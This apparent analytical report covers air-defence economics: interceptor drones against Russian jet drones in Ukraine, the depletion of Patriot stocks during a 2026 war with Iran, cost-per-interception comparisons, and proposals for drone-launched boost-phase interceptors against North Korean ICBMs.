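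An interceptor that reaches the right place must still hit the drone. At 300 km/h, it has to meet a jet drone flying at 500 km/h more or less head-on, at a combined speed of 800 km/h, so the last 100 metres take less than half a second. An interceptor flying at 600 km/h could follow the same drone and close that distance in 3.6 seconds, about as long as pilots have when they chase a Shahed today. For a human pilot, this extra time is probably the strongest reason to want an interceptor faster than its target.

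### Fighters, faster drones and guns

F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of the jet drones that Ukraine destroys, according to Drapatyi. That would be about 350 kills, or 50 a day, in a week like that of 22 to 28 November. Ukraine also uses MiG fighters against these drones, and Drapatyi said that both types of aircraft are short of air-to-air missiles. Jet drones have therefore forced Ukraine back towards using the expensive weapons that interceptor drones were supposed to save.

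If F-16s account for 40%, interceptor drones must account for well under 60%, because MiGs, ground-launched missiles, guns and jamming also contribute. Officials have given no separate figure for interceptor drones, so the rise in the interception rate from 55% to 77% is weak evidence that the new ones work. Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026) reports that Bullet interceptor drones, made by the Ukrainian company General Cherry, shot down 1,200 Shaheds in the month to late November, but this total is also inconclusive because it covers Shaheds in general.

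About twenty Ukrainian firms are competing to build a faster interceptor, according to Mukhina's *Twenty Ukrainian firms are racing to catch Russia's jet-powered Shaheds* (2026). Some have improved existing electric models. According to Udinmwen's *Ukraine's latest interceptor drone is already chasing Russia's fastest Shahed drones* (2026), the P1-Sun Jetkiller reaches 354 km/h. That is still slower than a jet drone's cruising speed. General Cherry has been developing a version of its Bullet with a booster, which should reach about 450 km/h. The company had to change the frame and use more heat-resistant materials. Heat is a problem for batteries too. Crews have begun training on another interceptor with a battery cooling system, according to the Associated Press report *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (ABC News, 2026).

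Other firms have turned to jet engines. Grim Tech aimed for 500 to 700 km/h and planned to present its model by the end of October. Firebolt Engineering's jet-powered Griffen was flying with two Air Force units at the start of September, according to Mukhina. Wild Hornets' new Sting S made its first kills against jet drones later that month and was moving towards mass production, according to Katola's *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (2026).

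Ukraine was short of fast interceptors in the autumn. Zelensky said in early October that Ukraine was testing five fast models and expected to have about 400 units of one of them by the end of the month, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine to build about 400 units of new model* (2026). If each of the 400 had destroyed a jet drone, they would have stopped about a tenth of October's launches. Manufacturers told the Associated Press that building enough interceptors and training the pilots could take up to six months, until the end of winter.

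The faster models will also cost much more. Rakhmanin gave prices of $15,000 to $20,000 for cheap versions and $45,000 to $100,000 for high-quality ones, and compared the result to a small cruise missile. He was discussing engines and guidance systems as well as complete interceptors, so these prices may not cover a whole aircraft. Rushton puts the cost of a Sting at around $2,300, which would make the new models roughly 7 to 43 times as expensive.

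If the fast interceptors succeed in 60% of attempts, the rate that Ukraine's Security Council gives for the slow ones, a kill would cost between $25,000 and $167,000. The lower figure is within the usual estimates for a propeller-driven Shahed, and a jet drone presumably costs Russia more than a propeller-driven one. The upper figure may well exceed the price of the target. Both figures are far below the price of a NASAMS missile, so Ukraine would save money on every jet drone it now stops with a missile, even if the kill cost as much as the drone or more.

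Engine supply could limit output regardless of funding. Rakhmanin said that Russia has at least two plants that make turbojets and can also buy cheap Chinese engines, whereas Ukraine can make only small quantities and China will not sell to it on the same terms. This would be a change from the first generation of interceptor drones, which use electric motors and parts that hobbyists can buy.

Guns have lost most of their value against jet drones. The drones' speed can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun teams from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola. Volodymyr Serdiuk, who commands an air-defence unit near Kyiv, told the Associated Press that the drones moved too fast for a proper lock. Its reporters watched one cross the unit's sector, too high and too fast for heavy machine guns, before the crew could do anything.

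Automation may recover a few of those seconds. Ukraine's 208th Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade said its armed ground robot shot down a jet drone on 23 November, according to Katola's *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (2026). A single kill, reported by the unit itself, shows little more than that this is possible. Automated turrets run by private companies have destroyed more than 60 targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, compared with over 8,000 drones and missiles destroyed by Ukraine's forces in October alone.

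### Twenty-six ballistic missiles in three months

Against ballistic missiles Ukraine had far less success. Its Air Force reported stopping eight ballistic and hypersonic missiles in September, 11 in October and seven in November up to the 24th. (A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way.) The Air Force does not say how many Russia fired. A research group, OSINT Frontline Data Lab, estimated 248 ballistic and 83 hypersonic missiles over 83 days, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). On that estimate the rate was

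26 ÷ 331 = 8%.

The uncertainty is in the number of missiles fired. The estimate works out at 120 a month. Taradiuk's *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says* (2026) reports Zelensky saying that Ukraine needs to intercept about 150 a month, which would lower the interception rate to 6%. Axe's *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (2026) gives 7% for October alone. All of these rates are so far below the 77% for jet drones that better counting would not close the gap.

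Interceptor drones are not used against ballistic missiles because they are too slow. A short-range ballistic missile may still be travelling at 2 km/s near the end of its flight, covering 10 km in five seconds. In that time, an interceptor drone flies about 420 metres at 300 km/h, or a little under a kilometre at 700 km/h, the most that any of the new models is supposed to reach. To hit the missile, the drone would have to be in the air already, at the right height and almost exactly on the missile's path, which the defenders do not know precisely enough in advance.

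Terminal guidance would also fail, because the missile crosses the last 100 metres in a twentieth of a second, and a camera taking 30 pictures a second would record only one or two in that time. These margins would still be far too small if the missile flew at half the speed. Patriot interceptors can hit ballistic missiles because they are fast rockets with their own radar seekers, and slow drones cannot replace them even in large numbers.

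Ukraine has very few Patriot missiles. Zelensky said in October that it was receiving about 12 a month from the United States, roughly a quarter of the number that had arrived under President Joe Biden. If all 12 hit, they would stop 8% of 150 missiles. This matches the observed rate partly by coincidence, since Ukraine can draw on older stocks and crews often fire two missiles at one target, but it shows how few missiles Ukraine can stop with this supply.

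Even those deliveries appear to have stopped. The Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was holding back about 60 Patriot missiles, some of which European countries had already paid for. The delayed shipments included eight missiles due in September and ten each in October and November. Zelensky later said no American PAC-2 or PAC-3 missiles, the two kinds that Patriot fires, had arrived since September, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Has Received No US Patriot Interceptors Since September Amid Russian Strikes*.

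If the 28 missiles due by November had arrived and every one had destroyed a target, Ukraine would have stopped 54 of the 331, or 16%. At the earlier rate of about 48 a month, three months' deliveries could have stopped at most 144, or 44%. The delay therefore explains part of the failure, and the smaller shipments explain more of it. The 8% is a poor measure of how well a Patriot missile performs once a crew fires it, because the launchers were often empty.

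Russia could make the shortage of interceptors worse. Air Force spokesman Yuriy Ihnat said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia capable of launching 300 ballistic missiles at Ukraine monthly* (2026) that Russia can launch that many a month, and that the lack of interceptors was forcing Ukraine to consider "asymmetrical" operations against targets in Russia. Such operations are attractive because a missile destroyed on the ground needs no interceptor.

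### Jamming, decoys, weather and attacks on the ground

Speed is Russia's most effective answer to interceptor drones so far, but jamming of the pilot's radio link is also a serious problem near the front. Further inland, the nearest Russian ground jammer may be hundreds of kilometres away, so Russia would have to carry jammers on the attack drones. Faster targets make any interruption more damaging. A pilot who loses the picture for two seconds while chasing a Shahed misses about 70 metres of the approach. A pilot meeting a jet drone head-on misses 440 metres and cannot make a second attempt. Automatic terminal guidance helps only if the pilot has already got close enough for the software to find the target.

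Decoys are less of a problem with jet drones than with Shaheds. The Gerbera and Parodiya decoys fly slowly, so a radar track at 500 km/h is very likely to be an armed drone and worth an expensive interceptor. This will last only until Russia builds a jet-powered decoy, whose engine would make it cost much more than the current plywood and foam ones. Russia can also confuse the defenders by changing its drones' routes and altitudes, as it did repeatedly in October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine.

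Bad weather hampers most interceptor drones because they find their targets with a camera. Drapatyi's range of 95 to 100% for slower Shaheds depended on conditions, so by his account bad weather can let one in twenty through. Jet drones can fly above low cloud, and the interceptor's pilot then sees nothing while it climbs through the cloud to reach them. Russia can use weather forecasts to choose which night to attack.

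Russia can also attack the people and equipment on the ground. Ukraine generally keeps such losses secret, so the damage to date is hard to judge. Radars are plainly more exposed than crews with vehicles, who can move after each shift, because a radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. Several crews may also depend on the same radar. According to the pursuit calculation, if losing a radar cut the warning distance from 30 km to 20 km, a crew could still guard a strip 47 km wide against propeller-driven Shaheds, but against jet drones at 500 km/h the strip would shrink from 16 km to 4 km.

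Factories that make interceptor drones are harder to move. Many companies make these drones, which spreads the risk, and small electric models don't need a large plant, but the new jet-powered ones depend on a few engine makers. Russia has been striking key industries and the power supply since the late summer, and over nine in ten of its ballistic missiles get through. Interceptor drones can help protect the factories against drone attacks, but the factories depend on Patriot batteries for defence against ballistic missiles, and those batteries have too few missiles even for the cities.

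## The war with Iran and the price of each interception

The Patriot missiles that Ukraine lacked were in heavy use in the Middle East. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, in a campaign the Americans call Operation Epic Fury. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Israel, American bases and the Arab states of the Gulf. According to the Moshe Dayan Center at Tel Aviv University, the Gulf monarchies had spent tens of billions of dollars over two decades on Patriot and on THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at greater heights than Patriot does. Neither they nor the United States had many weapons designed to stop slow, cheap drones.

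### What Iran launched

Iran launched the most on 1 March, with 867 drones and 339 missiles, by Kateryna Bondar's count in CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Over the next seven days, the daily total was between 190 and 392. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in the first eight days of March, more than half of all the drones and missiles Bondar recorded. Most of the drones were propeller-driven Shaheds, but the UAE's defence ministry also displayed the wreckage of a jet-powered Shahed-238, which most interceptor drones would be too slow to catch.

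Iran could not sustain its initial rate of fire. In the first four days it launched over 500 ballistic missiles and over 2,000 drones, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, but after a week it was launching 90% fewer ballistic missiles and 83% fewer drones. American and Israeli aircraft had destroyed many of its launchers. The UAE reported 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days and only 24 in the next three, according to *Race to the Bottom*, by the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann in Missile Matters. Hoffmann assumes 2.5 interceptors per missile, or roughly 410 in two days, and estimates that at that pace Emirati stocks would have run very low within a week. Bombing the launchers probably saved more interceptors than any change in how crews used them.

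By 30 March Iran had launched almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shaheds at Gulf countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). A ceasefire began on 8 April, but the fighting resumed, and another ceasefire in June quickly collapsed. In November Iran resumed attacks on its Gulf neighbours after a two-month lull, according to PBS News' *Iran fires at U.S. facility in Bahrain as Tehran resumes strikes* (2026).

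The UAE and Kuwait reported stopping 80 to 90% of what Iran launched at them in the first three weeks of the war. Drones were much harder to detect and defeat than missiles and caused more than twice as many hits, according to *The Eroding Shield* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank JINSA. But Iran launched about three times as many drones as ballistic missiles at the Gulf, so the number of hits does not show that an individual drone was more likely than a missile to get through.

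### What the defenders fired at the drones

Aircraft shot down most of the drones. According to Cancian and Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the Gulf states used helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and short-range ground defences against drones and kept Patriots mainly for ballistic and cruise missiles. Some aircraft used guns, while others fired air-to-air missiles such as the radar-guided AMRAAM, which costs $1.03 million, or the heat-seeking Sidewinder, which costs $447,000.

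FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*, based on interviews with American personnel, describes how fighter aircraft defended Israel in April 2024, when Iran sent more than 200 drones and missiles. The first group, eight F-15s with eight missiles each and four F-16s with six each, patrolled three corridors with 88 missiles in total. The pilots found the drones by radar, then used an infrared camera to check that each one was not a car on a desert road. They ran out of missiles within 20 minutes and handed over to the next group. The defence succeeded, but it needed more missiles in the air, regardless of their price.

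Mistakes become more likely when the sky is crowded. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences accidentally shot down three American F-15Es. Adding ground-based interceptors can make such accidents harder to avoid. At Al Tanf, an American base in Syria, the Coyote interceptor would not engage if it detected a friendly aircraft's transponder within ten miles, so fighters had to stay away from the base they were protecting.

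### A $4 million missile against a $35,000 drone

The most quoted price comparison of the war is between a $4 million PAC-3, the Patriot missile used against ballistic targets, and a $35,000 Shahed drone. Military Times (2026) calculates the ratio as 114 to 1. Korte (2026), in Stars and Stripes, gives $50,000 for a Shahed, which makes the ratio 80 to 1. At either ratio, the cost is ruinous if a defender has to take such shots night after night.

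Sources disagree about how often the United States and the Gulf states fired expensive interceptors at cheap drones. CSIS writes that the United States used Patriots and the ship-launched SM-6 against such drones only "in rare cases", although the Gulf states may have done so early in the war. C4ISRNET (2026) writes that the Pentagon used "hundreds" of Patriots against Shaheds. According to the Kyiv Post, a Ukrainian air force officer told The Times that he was astonished by reports of Gulf crews firing as many as eight Patriots at a single target, sometimes a cheap drone.

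The two accounts can be reconciled, because missile-defence systems could have fired hundreds of interceptors at drones while stopping only a small share of them. By mid-March the Gulf states and the American batteries there had stopped at least 887 missiles and 2,581 drones, according to The Economist's *$6m fireworks* (2026). Hoffmann suggested to the magazine that missile-defence systems had stopped 5 to 10% of the drones, which would have taken between 129 and 258 interceptors at one per drone. If two or three more were fired at each incoming missile, the total comes to between 1,900 and 2,900 interceptors, with only 7 to 9% of them fired at drones.

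Hoffmann's percentage is one expert's estimate, and the true figure could be higher for the first few days. But on these numbers, the defenders would still have used more than 90% of the interceptors if no crew had fired a Patriot at a drone, so they ran short mainly because of ballistic missiles.

### What happened to the stocks

The United States had about 2,330 Patriot interceptors before the war and used between 1,060 and 1,430 in the first 39 days, according to CSIS estimates reproduced in Small Wars Journal (2026). By 27 July it had between 759 and 827 left, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*. The stock of THAAD interceptors, which cost $12 million to $13 million each according to War on the Rocks, fell from 452 to between 234 and 278. These figures are estimates from budget documents because the real inventories are secret.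 In April, CSIS had estimated the pre-war THAAD stock at only 360. The Gulf states had used about 80% of their PAC-3s after five weeks, according to the Moshe Dayan Center.

By late July, the United States had used 1,500 Patriot interceptors, equal to two and a half years of production at the current rate of 600 a year. About half of that output goes to allies. Lockheed Martin plans to make 2,000 a year by 2030, and in July the Army announced a seven-year contract worth $58 billion. New orders take two to four years to arrive, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026). The same article cites a New York Times report that President Trump shelved plans to escalate the war partly because interceptors were running low.

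### What they bought in response

The largest known purchase was of the Merops, an American interceptor drone that Ukraine had already used against Shaheds. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Congress in April that the US Army had bought 13,000 within about eight days of the start of the war, at roughly $15,000 each, as Altman reported in *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds* (2026). That order comes to $195 million, the price of 49 Patriot interceptors. A crew launches the Merops with compressed air, usually from a pickup truck, and it flies at about 280 km/h to a range of 20 km. Driscoll said that it had protected American troops, but did not say how many Shaheds it had shot down or where.

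The Merops has a better-documented record in Ukraine, although one popular claim about it should be treated with caution. In November 2025 a US Army officer told Janes that it had destroyed about $200 million worth of Shaheds with about $15 million worth of interceptors. At $15,000 each, that is 1,000 interceptors. Even if every one hit, each Shahed would have to cost $200,000 for the claim to be right, almost six times the CSIS estimate of $35,000. At the CSIS estimate, 1,000 hits would have destroyed $35 million worth of Shaheds, which would still be a good return on $15 million.

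Interceptor drones made in Ukraine were harder to get. *Ukraine could lift arms-exports ban this year as would-be buyers line up* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Ukraine's ban on arms exports was still in force in May. The UAE secured exclusive rights in the Gulf to interceptors from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, but a critical shortage of operators delayed the first deliveries, according to *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (Intelligence Online, 2026). President Zelensky had warned in March that the drones were useless without Ukrainian pilots and software, and Ukraine sent about 200 specialists to the region. *Ukraine agrees to export drones to US for Pentagon plan, source says* (Arab News, 2026) reports that in July Ukraine let six companies export about 100 drones each to the United States for a Pentagon programme. That is enough for testing, and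 the permission covered drones in general, not specifically interceptors.

The Coyote, made by the American company RTX, is a jet-powered interceptor drone that a small rocket launches from a rail. Some reports put its price at about $100,000, while the U.S. Army's *Army announces rapid acquisition authority contract for Coyote Interceptors* (2024) gives $75 million for 600, or $125,000 each. By late 2024, Army officials had credited it with 170 combat kills in the Middle East, Africa and Europe, according to TWZ's *Army Coyote Drone Hunting Drones Have Scored 170 Combat Kills*. No comparable figure exists for the war with Iran.

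Coyote's price per interception may be twice its unit price. At Al Tanf, each launcher held two Coyotes, and the operator had to fire both at a single drone for a good chance of a hit. Reloading took about 45 minutes. In March 2026 the United States proposed to sell the UAE ten Coyote systems with 240 interceptors, plus radars and launchers, for $2.1 billion, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army to Secure Coyote Interceptors in First Long-Term Deal* (2026). Fired in pairs, 240 Coyotes can engage 120 drones, fewer than the average of 178 a day that the UAE faced in the first eight days of March.

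In July 2026 two American companies presented cheaper weapons at the Farnborough Airshow in England. X-Bow's Buckler is a supersonic missile that the company says will cost less than $100,000. It has completed a flight test of its motor and handling but has not been used in combat. Newdick (2026), in *X-Bow Unveils Sub-$100K Buckler Supersonic Drone Interceptor*, writes that its price and performance are still unproven. X-Bow designed it for drones that fly below 5.5 km and slower than 460 km/h. Russia's newest jet drones can exceed both limits, although the Buckler may also be able to hit some cruise missiles. Lockheed Martin showed a cheaper Patriot interceptor and the Morfius X-Rotor, a reusable drone that disables other drones with microwaves. Lockheed says one Morfius can stop more than 50 drones in one flight.

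The table compares the price of one shot with that of a $35,000 Shahed. It does not allow for misses.

| Interceptor | Price | Price in Shaheds | Combat record against drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 | $4 million | 114 | perhaps 5–10% of drone kills over the Gulf |
| AMRAAM | $1.03 million | 29 | kills over the Gulf, number unknown |
| Sidewinder | $447,000 | 13 | used heavily in April 2024 |
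| Coyote | $100,000–125,000 | 3 to 4 | 170 kills by late 2024 |
| Buckler | under $100,000 | under 3 | none |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 | many kills in Ukraine, no figures for the Gulf |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | $2,000–4,000 | about 0.1 | thousands of kills in Ukraine |

### The case for cheap interceptors

When an interception costs more than the attack drone, an attacker can gain even from drones that never reach their targets. Bondar describes Iran's campaign this way. Iran sent drones in large waves, accepted that it would lose most of them and made the defenders use up interceptors. A rich defender can bear the expense for a while but may still run short of missiles. Using one PAC-3 missile against each of the 2,000 drones that Iran launched in four days would take more than three years of PAC-3 production. Bondar therefore wants the United States to make large numbers of cheap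 interceptor drones its first layer of defence and to save Patriots for missiles.

Tom Karako, who directs the Missile Defense Project at CSIS, told Fox News that "capacity is even more important than cheap". Cheap interceptors are usually available in larger numbers, but not always. The United States was making only about 100 Coyotes a month, according to UNITED24 Media, or 1,200 a year. That is only twice the output of PAC-3s, even though a Coyote costs about a thirtieth as much, and crews may have to fire Coyotes in pairs. The Merops order was more useful for adding capacity because the Army could get thousands quickly.

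Peter Mitchell, the air defence officer who rejects the cost-exchange test in writing for the Modern War Institute, agrees that firing a PAC-3 at a cheap drone is unsustainable, but he objects to applying the same calculation to faster weapons. In October 2024 Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night. If 10% had reached Israeli cities, 20 warheads of 750 kg each would have exploded there, and no cheaper interceptor could have prevented it. The long-range systems also have the radars that help cheaper ones find their targets. The 2026 war supports Mitchell's main point. Cancian and Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, published by CSIS in July, found "no good alternatives" to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles.

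By Mitchell's test of the loss prevented, a $4 million interceptor is cheap if it saves a $2.5 billion destroyer. In general, a shot is worth taking if

chance of stopping the weapon × damage it would otherwise be expected to do > price of the shot.

Suppose a drone has an even chance of destroying a $100 million radar, so the expected damage is $50 million. A Patriot with a 90% chance of stopping the drone prevents $45 million of that for $4 million, so a commander with nothing else to fire should use it. But three Merops, each with a 60% chance, would stop the drone 94% of the time for $45,000. The radar's value is a reason to defend it well, and the cheaper interceptors do that slightly better here. This assumes that the three succeed or fail independently. In fog all three might miss, which is a good reason to keep a Patriot in reserve.

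The shortage of Patriot interceptors further strengthens the case for using cheap interceptors against drones. Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped only one ballistic missile in a Russian attack in the summer of 2026 because it had no Patriot interceptors. If a crew fires a Patriot at a drone and then has none for a ballistic missile, the true cost of the shot is the damage that missile does, which may be far more than $4 million. Mitchell's own reasoning about losses therefore implies that crews should leave drones to other defences whenever they can.

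### Small missiles instead of drones

Vitaliy Goncharuk accepts the need for cheap interceptors but thinks most armies are buying the wrong kind. Goncharuk (2026) argues in *Cheap Missiles, Not Drones, Will Win the Next Air War*, published by War on the Rocks in May, that a propeller limits an interceptor's speed and height in ways engineers cannot fix. A propeller-driven interceptor can only attack a jet drone head-on, which lowers its chance of a hit. Goncharuk proposes a small missile that finds and follows its target without an operator and costs between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars. Drones and ground robots would carry these missiles to where they are needed.

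Russia switched to jet drones a month later, and Ukraine had to use F-16s against them, which supported much of the argument. But Goncharuk was wrong that Iran had not yet used jet-powered Shaheds in the Gulf, since the UAE displayed wreckage from them in March.

The proposal's weakness is that nobody makes the missile at that price. Goncharuk cites Iran's 358, a missile that can shoot down drones, but it reportedly costs around $90,000, and the Buckler is in the same price range. He acknowledges that few companies make rocket motors and missile guidance, that engineers with the right experience are scarce, and that a start-up building missiles faces strict export rules from the beginning. He runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, so he has a commercial interest in weapons that steer themselves.

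The choice between interceptor drones and small missiles may matter less than the title suggests, because Ukraine's fast interceptor drones could cost between $15,000 and $100,000, which overlaps with the price of these missiles. A $15,000 Merops is fast enough to catch propeller-driven Shaheds, which still made up most of Iran's drones, so using a supersonic missile against them wastes money.

### The cost of stopping one raid

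Iran's attack of 1 March shows how much cheap interceptors can save. Suppose that the defenders stop all 867 drones and all 339 missiles, and that every missile is ballistic. Crews fire two Patriots at each missile, the usual minimum in the Gulf, and one at each drone. With Patriots alone the cost is

(339 × 2 + 867) × $4 million = $6.18 billion.

The defenders would fire 1,545 Patriots, two thirds of the American pre-war stock, in a day.

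Now suppose that they use Merops against the drones. Ukraine needed about four sorties per kill in February 2026, so four Merops for each drone is a cautious assumption:

339 × 2 × $4 million + 867 × 4 × $15,000 = $2.76 billion.

This saves $3.4 billion, or 55%. It also leaves 867 Patriots in store, enough to engage another 433 ballistic missiles.

The defenders did not use Patriots against most drones, so the real saving would be smaller. In the last row of the table, which is closer to what happened, Patriots stop a tenth of the drones, the upper end of Hoffmann's estimate, and Sidewinders stop the rest.

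| Defence | Patriots fired | Cost of stopping missiles | Cost of stopping drones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriots only | 1,545 | $2.71 billion | $3.47 billion | $6.18 billion |
| Patriots and Merops | 678 | $2.71 billion | $0.05 billion | $2.76 billion |
| Patriots and Sidewinders | 765 | $2.71 billion | $0.70 billion | $3.41 billion |

Compared with the last row, Merops save about $650 million, or 19%, and 87 Patriots. Even this estimate is somewhat too high, because aircraft shot down some drones with guns, though it leaves out the cost of flying the aircraft.

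The result depends more on how many drones the Merops stop than on the price of each Merops. If a tenth of the drones get past and crews fire a Patriot at each, the bill rises by about $350 million, nearly seven times the cost of all the Merops. Driscoll has said large orders could cut the price of a Merops to between $3,000 and $5,000. A cut from $15,000 to $5,000 would save $35 million in this raid, the same amount as stopping one more drone in every hundred with a Merops instead of a Patriot.

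Iran would still spend less than the defenders on the drones alone. Its 867 drones cost about $30 million at $35,000 each, while the Merops interceptors would cost $52 million. The costs would be equal if the defenders needed only 2.3 Merops per drone, or if the price of each Merops fell to $8,750.

With Merops handling the drones, 98% of the defenders' spending goes on intercepting the 339 ballistic missiles. Cheaper interceptor drones cannot reduce that part. To reduce it, the defenders would need to find a cheaper way to stop ballistic missiles in flight or destroy more of them before launch.

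## Proposals to shoot down ballistic missiles from drones near the launch site

American physicists and engineers have proposed keeping large drones in the air near a hostile country, ready to fire rockets at ICBMs in their boost phase. A drone is far too slow to hit a ballistic missile, but the rocket it carries would be fast enough. The drone would be a reusable launcher, unlike an interceptor drone, which destroys itself. This is the only design in which drones would be an alternative to satellites for shooting down the same missiles.

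### Garwin and Postol's Airborne Patrol

The best-known proposal came from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb in 1951, and Theodore Postol, a professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Airborne Patrol to Destroy DPRK ICBMs in Powered Flight* (Garwin and Postol, 2017) suggests arming the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven American drone, for use only against North Korea. The long-winged version can patrol 800 km from its base for about 37 hours, and the base would be in South Korea or Japan. Each Reaper would carry two rockets weighing 500 to 660 kg each. In an article on the same plan, Goodby and Postol give the aircraft's payload as 3,000 pounds (1,360 kg), just enough for two of the heavier rockets, which together weigh 1,320 kg.

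Garwin and Postol told Congress that the system needed no new technology and could be in place by 2020. They also thought North Korea might take negotiations more seriously if the United States could shoot down North Korean test missiles and satellite launchers in peacetime.

Garwin and Postol soon improved the rocket in *Technical Refinements in Design Features of the Airborne Patrol* (2018) by assuming a lighter seeker, which cut the rocket's weight to 490 kg and raised its top speed from 4 to 5 km/s. The front section, which hits the missile, has its own motor and can change its velocity by another 2 km/s. It needs this ability because the defenders cannot fully predict the missile's path. The missile may turn, and its acceleration depends on the weight of its payload, which the defenders do not know.

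Five drones would patrol at all times, at least 100 km from the North Korean coast. They could fire two rockets at each of five ICBMs launched together. Garwin and Postol warned against a lighter rocket that others had suggested, with a speed of 3.5 km/s and only 0.5 km/s for steering. They estimated that it would miss about half the time but did not show how they arrived at that figure.

### How far the rockets could reach

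The reach of a drone's rocket, like that of an orbital interceptor, is its speed multiplied by the time left after release. That time runs out shortly before the missile's engines stop, because the missile is by then fast enough to reach the nearer parts of the United States. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, but the American Physical Society calculates that defenders must hit it within 260 seconds to protect Alaska as well.

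In Garwin and Postol's main example, the drone fires 50 seconds after the missile's launch and the rocket hits at 250 seconds. The formula gives a reach of 200 s × 5 km/s = 1,000 km, but their detailed calculation gives 685 km, because the rocket takes 25 seconds to reach full speed and must climb to 370 km against gravity. Their two results for the 4 km/s rocket, 285 and 390 km, are also about 70% of what the formula gives, so subtracting 30% from the formula's result is a fair correction. A slower rocket loses more. At 3.5 km/s, the reach in the same example is 320 km, less than half of the formula's 700 km.

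The table applies this to a 5 km/s rocket. It uses the American Physical Society's earliest firing times, which leave no time for a human decision. For China's silo missiles, it uses the full burn time that Lair and colleagues assume.

| Missile | Latest useful hit | Rocket fired | Reach by the formula | Reach less 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 260 s | 65 s | 975 km | 680 km |
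| Hwasong-15, with 30 s to decide | 260 s | 95 s | 825 km | 580 km |
| Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 145 s | 45 s | 500 km | 350 km |
| Hwasong-18, with 30 s to decide | 145 s | 75 s | 350 km | 245 km |
| Missile in China's new silos | 190 s | 45 s | 725 km | 510 km |

An attacker could shorten the time further. American defence studies found that designers could build long-range missiles that burn out in less than a minute, according to *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026). An interceptor fired 45 seconds after the missile's launch would then have at most 15 seconds to fly before burnout. It would still be accelerating and would cover little more than 20 km.

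### North Korea's two missiles

These distances are measured from the drone to the point beneath the interception, not to the launch site. Missiles bound for the United States fly north and north-east from North Korea, so the drone's rocket often has to intercept them hundreds of kilometres inside China. A rocket fired from over the Sea of Japan therefore has to chase the missile from behind.

Intercepting the missile later does not help much. Garwin (2022), in *Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean Hwasong-15 Launched Against the United States*, pointed out that a hit at 285 seconds would still keep a warhead aimed at Boston from landing on American soil. But the extra 25 seconds would add at most 125 km to the interceptor's reach, while the missile, by then moving at about 6 km/s, would travel another 150 km, mostly away from the drone.

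Wells, Priedhorsky and colleagues (2024), in *Drone-based, Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean ICBMs*, calculated where the drones would have to be, and the American Physical Society adopted their results. Their test case is a launch from Chunggang-up, on the Chinese border and a little over 200 km from North Korea's east coast. Drones over a strip of the Sea of Japan could intercept a Hwasong-15 aimed at Boston with a 5 km/s rocket, provided that they are safe 100 km from the coast. If they have to stay 200 km away, almost none of that strip is usable. A 4 km/s rocket cannot protect Boston from either distance, though it can protect Los Angeles.

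The design is almost useless against the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. Even the faster interceptor could not protect Boston from any safe position. It could protect Los Angeles only from a very small area 100 km off the coast, and from nowhere safe if the defenders took 30 seconds to decide. A drone in that area would be more than 300 km from the launch site at Chunggang-up, and the missile would be flying away from it. Some other launch sites are easier to cover, but North Korea would choose which site and missile to use.

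Garwin disputed the 2022 version of the Society's report, saying that its results for a 5 km/s rocket were really those for a rocket slower than 4 km/s. In its 2025 revision, the Society defines a rocket's speed as the speed it reaches after losses to gravity and air resistance, which should meet this objection. The Society also accepts that drones in the 100 km strip could defend the whole continental United States against the Hwasong-15, so the two sides are now fairly close on this older missile.

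Garwin also replied, in October 2022, that North Korea had still not tested a solid-fuelled ICBM, 19 years after the Society's first study had warned of one. North Korea tested one, the Hwasong-18, the following year. If the patrol had started in 2020 as planned, it would have had about three years before North Korea flew a missile that the patrol could barely reach. Garwin believed that an early deployment would have delayed North Korea's missiles by several years, but there is no way to check this.

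Firing sooner might recover some of the lost reach. Garwin and Postol assumed a release time of 50 seconds for liquid-fuelled missiles, 15 seconds less than the Society did. By the formula, that difference adds 75 km of reach. Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, simulated orbital interceptors that launch as soon as defenders identify a threat, then correct their course in flight. The method should also work for rockets on drones. It depends on detecting the missile launch reliably within seconds, which Priedhorsky and Wells leave for later work.

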